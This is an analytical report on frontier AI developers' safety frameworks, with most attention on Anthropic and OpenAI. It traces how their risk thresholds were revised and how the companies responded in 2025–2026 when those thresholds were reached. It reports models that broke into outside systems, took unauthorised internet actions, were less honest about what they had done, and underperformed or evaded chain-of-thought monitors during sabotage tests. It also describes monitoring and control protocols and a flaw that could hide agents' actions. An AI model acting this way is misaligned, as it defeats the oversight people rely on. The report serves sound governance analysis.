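The developer loosened its testing requirements well before it loosened the promise they supported. Under version 1, staff ran prespecified tests every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the prespecified tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

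Anthropic published a review of its own compliance at the same time. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company reasonably explained that quarterly deadlines had led to rushed work and that nobody knew how to measure such a margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic dealt with the late tests and the missing margin partly by changing the rule, which a bank that misses its capital requirement can't do.

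Version 2.2 made a smaller change in May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model. The ASL-3 security standard already did not have to protect against employees working for a highly capable foreign state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. That may be right for the model it had then, but the change removed the bribed employee from the scenarios the standard had to cover.

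In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the general promise. The company argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, so the world could become less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The commentator thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

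Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes, and version 3.1 of its policy added a sentence that says so explicitly. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes these as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Both steps slow Anthropic down, but neither depends on a test result, and until Anthropic writes them into its policy, it can drop them without amending that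 policy.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and separately those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. The company does not promise to adopt the second set if other developers don't.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the gap between what the company plans to do and what it recommends depends on the risk. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its recommendations for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, and for the risk that a misaligned model sabotages important work. The gap is wider for models that could help a well-funded team design a new weapon. For these, the policy recommends protection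 strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, which would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to share policy recommendations with governments.

The gap is widest for models that automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders from using such a model to cause a catastrophe, which would likely require controls that also bind the chief executive. Its own plan lists projects such as ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, and better attacks on its own safeguards. Under the invented developer's table, training would halt if hired attackers copied the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, whereas under Anthropic's plan the company would work on security while training continues.

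Anthropic reports progress on these projects in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. Some goals are specific enough that it would be clear if the company missed them. One was to develop an internal method for finding ways past the filters on weapons advice that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. If it had missed the goal, it would have had to report that, but could still have released its next model.

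### Who approves a Risk Report

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the routes to catastrophe the company considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This requirement brings in the broad definition of risk that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises concerns about, although Anthropic must still describe the absolute danger separately.

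The procedure runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. They also make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it.
4. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

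The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. However, they must approve the report themselves when an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because the argument is convenient and gets easier to make as the industry gets more dangerous. But the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to judge whether the argument played a major role. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the vote could justify the decision mainly by low absolute risk and mention competitors only briefly.

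Anthropic also doesn't make each launch depend on a Risk Report. It publishes the reports on a schedule, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days, and the company could be using the model during that time.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and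 have 30 days to comment, so under the normal procedure their comments arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. A disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed could embarrass Anthropic, but under the policy it can't stop a model.

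A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't judge whether the decisions were right. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. Between February and July 2026, the company issued five versions of the policy.

### The moving threshold for automated AI research

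Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI dangerously speeds up AI research. This threshold matters more than the others because it also determines which models count as highly capable.

| Version | What counted as crossing the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research work, or can dramatically speed up scaling |
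| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but the doubling refers to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that AI plausibly caused |

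The clarification in version 3.1 makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. Suppose instead that AI tools double what researchers achieve, while the supply of chips grows as before. Even if all the extra work turns into better algorithms, efficiency improves ninefold and the total gain is 27-fold. Progress would then be only one and a half times as fast as normal, well short of the threshold.

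Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic chose this test because it wants to catch progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend might stay steady. However, a company could then depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold. The words "or expects" broaden the threshold, since they let Anthropic declare it met before the acceleration shows up in its data.

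Version 3.0 removed the lower level, automation of entry-level research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level, while admitting that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its later frontier models whether or not they reached the level. The definition of a new kind of biological or chemical weapon also changed, from one that does damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 in version 3.0 to one that does comparable damage in the current text, which is stricter because it covers less destructive weapons. The same revision changed the test from whether the model gives significant help to whether it can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that a team would otherwise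 have to recruit.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared the research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before, the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers a company's pace as well as a model's ability. But the rule on outside review applies only to a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the declaration required a review.

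### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says a Critical model can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them, all without human direction.

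OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is the closest any of the five frameworks comes to an automatic halt. Its restart condition is weaker than the invented rule's, though, because OpenAI itself decides what safeguards would be adequate and whether it has achieved them.

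For AI research, OpenAI's Critical level includes improving a model by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research. A company whose research ran three times as fast as before could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level, so the names of thresholds are little help in comparing two developers.

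OpenAI's staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

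The sequence lets a chief executive reject the group's advice without publishing the disagreement, and that decision stands unless the board acts. A default hold that lifted only when the board agreed would put the burden on the people who want to proceed. The sequence also depends on strong staff at its lowest level. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

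Some of OpenAI's firmest rules are now outside the Preparedness Framework. Since August 2026, the company has required automated monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The system checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost, Constantin reports. This rule ties a level of capability to a definite action with a known cost, so it resembles a capital requirement more than anything in the framework does. In November the company described its safeguards by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has the full list). These safeguards cover research and internal use, which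 a rule that applies only to release would miss.

### When a competitor is careless

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written the kind of escape clause that Karnofsky's primer allowed for, but their clauses put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

At OpenAI, the safeguards apply unless the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may then lower its own requirements, provided that:

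- doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Anthropic starts from flexibility and takes on a duty only if it has good evidence about its competitors. An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
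- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose three companies are two months apart, and two are careful but one isn't. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first duty doesn't apply. One competitor lacks a strong safety argument, so the second doesn't either. The appendix therefore doesn't require a delay, however bad Anthropic's own test results are. The company says it is in roughly this situation. In a passage that Lotz quotes, Amodei wrote that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If other companies copied this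 text, one careless rival would be enough to release them all from the duty.

Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, OpenAI could lower its safeguards in the same case only after the careless company's model had been released, or at least confirmed to exist, and it would have to say publicly that it was doing so. Fear of losing the race would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to stay more protective than the rival, but this requirement means very little if the rival has hardly any protection. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen, which makes it easier for risk to increase gradually.

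Google DeepMind's 2025 text is vaguer. It says that adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify a change or require the company to announce one.

### Whether any scenario result triggers an action

All of these frameworks start with scenarios. Google DeepMind works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum ability the model would need to do so. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible route to severe harm, among other conditions, before it tracks a danger. After setting a threshold, the company tests the model's ability and makes little further use of the scenario.

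Anthropic returns to scenarios in its Risk Reports. The section on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a threat model and specific pathways to harm, then argues for eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. The section assesses each pathway separately and uses those assessments to reach an overall judgement. This is proper scenario analysis, and it gives critics definite claims to challenge. But it doesn't state a level of risk at which Anthropic would have to act. If a reviewer persuaded the company that a claim was only "somewhat likely" to hold, management would have to decide then how to respond.

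Meta's 2025 framework is the exception because it ties decisions directly to scenarios. Meta's staff write scenarios that end in catastrophe and assess whether a model would make one possible. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the danger, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly without making the whole scenario possible, Meta holds back release until it has reduced the risk. A developer could use this structure almost unchanged in the invented rule. But once a second company has a model that can do the same thing, both companies can argue that neither model "uniquely" enables the scenario, so the condition for stopping no longer applies.

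Developers tie their decisions a little more closely to stress tests of safeguards. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required safeguards to withstand intensive attack by testers before general release of a sufficiently dangerous model. Under the current version, the company plans to keep its protections at least as strong as before, and it uses the results of such attacks as evidence in a report. OpenAI likewise uses attacks on its safeguards as evidence that they are sufficient, and sets no fixed pass mark.

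xAI does have pass marks. Under its 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can check a number like that, but these numbers are weak. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, somebody who tried 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass the honesty test. xAI chose limits its models could meet, and it doesn't explain what harm they would prevent. It also reserves the right to release a model with a bad cybersecurity result if defenders would gain more than attackers.

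### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison so far is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. It graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new ideas.

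Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown dangers. Without a risk tolerance, nobody can use a scenario to work out how strong safeguards need to be. A developer that has not specified when it would pause can keep training while meeting every commitment it has published.

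The scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ a lot from what they do. A developer with excellent security and a short document would score badly. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Campos and Papadatos, who worked on the study, had earlier proposed the framework based on explicit tolerances and paired thresholds, and a company with a different approach to safety would lose marks. A reader who thinks numerical tolerances give false precision has reason to discount the totals somewhat, but the missing pause thresholds are a problem on almost any view.

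The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite by about three months. Version 3.4 would probably gain marks for Risk Reports and outside review and lose some for dropping the general promise to pause. Its total score could rise even though the policy ties a bad result less firmly to a halt. Further changes are likely soon because OpenAI is rewriting its framework and Anthropic plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

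## What happened when thresholds were reached

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced more than once that they had reached a threshold in their own framework or could not rule out having done so. Most of these announcements led to new safeguards or more reporting, and work continued. The exception was OpenAI's finding about Astra, which led the company to stop some of its work on the model. Both companies also halted training in 2026 for reasons that no threshold covered. Those halts are easy to confuse with Astra's because several happened in the same few weeks.

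### Thresholds that stopped nothing

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, including filters on weapons advice and tighter security for the model's weights. These were ready on launch day, so Anthropic did not have to pause development or release.

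The gap in filtering contractors' chats that The Next Web reported began the same month as the safeguard, so part of the protection was missing from the start. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from known weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog ai.rud.is. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic can presumably identify them, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it sounds. Still, a threshold finding had called for this filter, and the company took eleven months to notice that a large volume of use lacked it.

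OpenAI gave earlier warning of its biology threshold. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching High capability and outlined stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later, again without a pause, it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High, with the new safeguards in place.

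More than a year later, OpenAI still calls the High rating precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 56 percent, compared with a baseline of 31 percent, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra beat the baseline on three of the four tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. But OpenAI thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. A developer can use such a test to justify keeping a safeguard, but not to determine whether the next model needs a stronger one.

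Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview in April 2026 affected customers more, since most of them couldn't use the model at all. No threshold required it, though, because none of the four in Anthropic's policy covers hacking. Management simply chose to restrict access, so the policy had no condition for widening it later, and outsiders had no finding to wait for. (The US government's order in June that Anthropic withdraw two models is a separate matter, since no company rule triggered it.)

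### The halts of July 2026

OpenAI halted access to an internal model in the summer of 2026 because of how it behaved. The model could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, and OpenAI credits it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that this persistence also gave the model more chances to take actions that users had not authorised. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed the problem, which appeared only during a limited, monitored rollout to staff. The company built new tests from the failures and had restored limited access by 22 July.

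After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems the same month, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had held back its largest planned run for longer. The company did not reply to questions about when the two-week halt began, according to Shepparton News.

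The Preparedness Framework didn't require these halts. Before August, OpenAI had not rated any model above High in cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, not during research. OpenAI stopped because it had learned from an incident, not from any capability score, that its research environment was unsafe.

### How the Astra finding stopped work

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It based this conclusion on internal test results from the previous few days and expert opinion, and published it the next day without waiting to confirm it. A model can reach the Critical threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

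Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them and let the rest continue. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the new environments first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

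OpenAI published its list of controls in the same post as the finding, so it could argue that the framework's halt on developing a Critical model never applied because it had already specified adequate safeguards. A company can avoid the halt by preparing its list in advance, which is reasonable only if the controls are good.

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of what caused the wider slowdown. On 18 August, it said the two-week halt was a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. On 1 September, it linked the halt to the Hugging Face incident. The table follows the later account where the two differ.

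| What OpenAI did | When | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | July, immediately after the incident | Hugging Face incident |
| Halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Before 18 August | Hugging Face incident |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
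| Paused Astra work that fell short of the stricter controls | From 7 August | Critical finding |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Critical finding |
| Limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers | At release | Critical finding |

If the later account is right, the framework caused less of the stoppage than readers of August's headlines would have assumed. The two-week halt, which got most of the attention, would probably have happened even if Astra had been bad at hacking. The framework led to the pause on particular Astra jobs and to stronger protection before release.

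### The 30-minute rule and its cost

OpenAI introduced monitoring that summer with a deadline much like the invented developer's. When the detectors flag suspicious activity, larger automated systems examine what the model did. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

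Suppose an alert arrives at 3:00 and the staff on duty think there is an 80 percent chance it is harmless. If they can't prove it is harmless by 3:30, they should stop the run. The rule requires the people who want to continue to prove that it is safe, and the deadline stops anyone from keeping a dangerous run going by asking for more time to investigate.

OpenAI's pause still depends on someone acting. OpenAI wrote only that the teams are "expected to pause", although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the pause as automatic. Anthropic built a tool that relies less on its staff. It ends a task by itself when a model's actions look like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, then alerts a person.

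Monitoring takes about 20 percent more compute, but only for the inference that OpenAI monitors, and the amount varies a lot between jobs. A monitored job that uses 1,000 chips for inference would typically need about 200 more. OpenAI also reported that its new security work came at great cost and delayed its research, but gave no figure.

The halt came at an awkward time for OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026, in Chinese) reports that, according to figures investors had received, the company's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. However, Liu also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to launch a new model soon and thought the halt would affect only later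 ones, so most of the disruption was to products that customers weren't yet expecting.

### What allowed Astra's release

By 1 September, OpenAI no longer had much doubt that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's experts had given the model a goal and ordinary research tools, and had supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra broke the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

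An outside test by Irregular was less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the threshold refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra fell short. To its credit, it declared the threshold met anyway.

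OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion and two days after confirming it. The company had to show that it had "sufficiently minimized" the danger that criminals would misuse the model and the danger that the model would attack something on its own initiative.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would get through at least once 83 percent of the time. The actual risk is lower because OpenAI chose difficult requests for the test and has further filters separate from the model's own refusals. It also kept the strongest hacking features from most customers at first. But Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical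 source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access.

To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added a tempting target in the surrounding security system. Sol went for the target in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

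These are large improvements, but a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true failure rate of 3 percent could still pass 100 tests in a row, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card six days after the release, saying that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

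Monitoring was the weakest part of the case for release. OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, as a second layer of defence in case the model misbehaved. But OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check, and less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

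In OpenAI's defence, these failures mostly appeared when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. But OpenAI was therefore relying more on the model to behave well while its main method of detecting misbehaviour was getting worse. A reviewer with the power to refuse approval might reasonably have asked for better monitoring first.

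Nobody outside the company had that power. The framework set no pass mark for the safeguards, so outsiders can see that they improved but not how good they had to be. OpenAI likewise restarted its largest run on 28 August after judging that its new requirements were in place. The invented developer could have restarted only after two independent teams of attackers had failed.

Later evidence supports the case for an outside check. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed findings from their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

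### More halts, and a cancelled release

Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In another, a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access. Anthropic cut off most outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards.

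Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. It had probably already paused some training by then. Its public position would have misled anyone who relied on it to judge what the company was doing, although Anthropic may have distinguished pausing some training from slowing down overall.

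OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had also disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The promise included no test, so OpenAI could declare itself confident at any time.

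OpenAI did more than the promise required. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, repaired the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and blocked internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It was sensible to attack the environments and repair them before restarting, though an outside team would have made the test more convincing. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no way to know that the pause was over.

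During that halt, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was the successor to the Astra that customers had been using since 3 September. The earlier model stayed in use, and the next day OpenAI published safety information about new agents built on it.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns and management accepted them. Zeff reported that OpenAI was dropping the release and would work on the safety of later models, although Beaumont called the decision a delay.

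This was the clearest case of a test result deciding a release, though it involved no published capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The comparison with its predecessor suggests a rule that a new model must not be less honest or less obedient than the last. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company release a bad model if the previous one was equally bad.

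Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a strict standard or the model was so bad that it would have failed any standard.

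### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. According to the public version of its Risk Report, AI made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

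*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more candid private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement accurately described the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders learned of the difference between the two versions only because METR had access to both.

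On 5 November, METR published both its review of the Risk Report and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July. In the assessment, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

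These numbers don't show whether Anthropic had met its own definition. METR looked mainly at well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers AI capabilities overall. The threshold also compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline period may not reflect that pace. Even if the two measures were identical, a central estimate of two would mean roughly even odds that the true figure was above the threshold.

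The public can't check METR's reasoning in detail. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors could use a description of how AI speeds up research at one company. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

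In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to declare that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

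The declaration came 118 days after 15 July, when METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. If progress was twice as fast as before, those four months brought almost eight months of progress at the old rate. A delay that long removes much of the value of an early-warning threshold.

### What the declaration required

After Anthropic's declaration, its policy required it to continue the safety projects it had planned for this threshold and to explain the risk in its regular reports, but not to stop anything. The policy's two duties to delay, which depend on competitors, do not seem to have applied. The six-week training delay that Amodei disclosed that month was voluntary.

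It is unclear whether the declaration required an outside review of a future Risk Report, because Anthropic could argue that no existing model had triggered the requirement. METR's review of the August report shows why outside scrutiny is most useful when a company is close to a threshold.

Anthropic's approach has a reasonable defence. METR agreed that the immediate risk was low, and an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. If a company had to shut down at the first warning, it would have a strong reason never to issue one. The disclosure also gave governments and competitors information they could act on.

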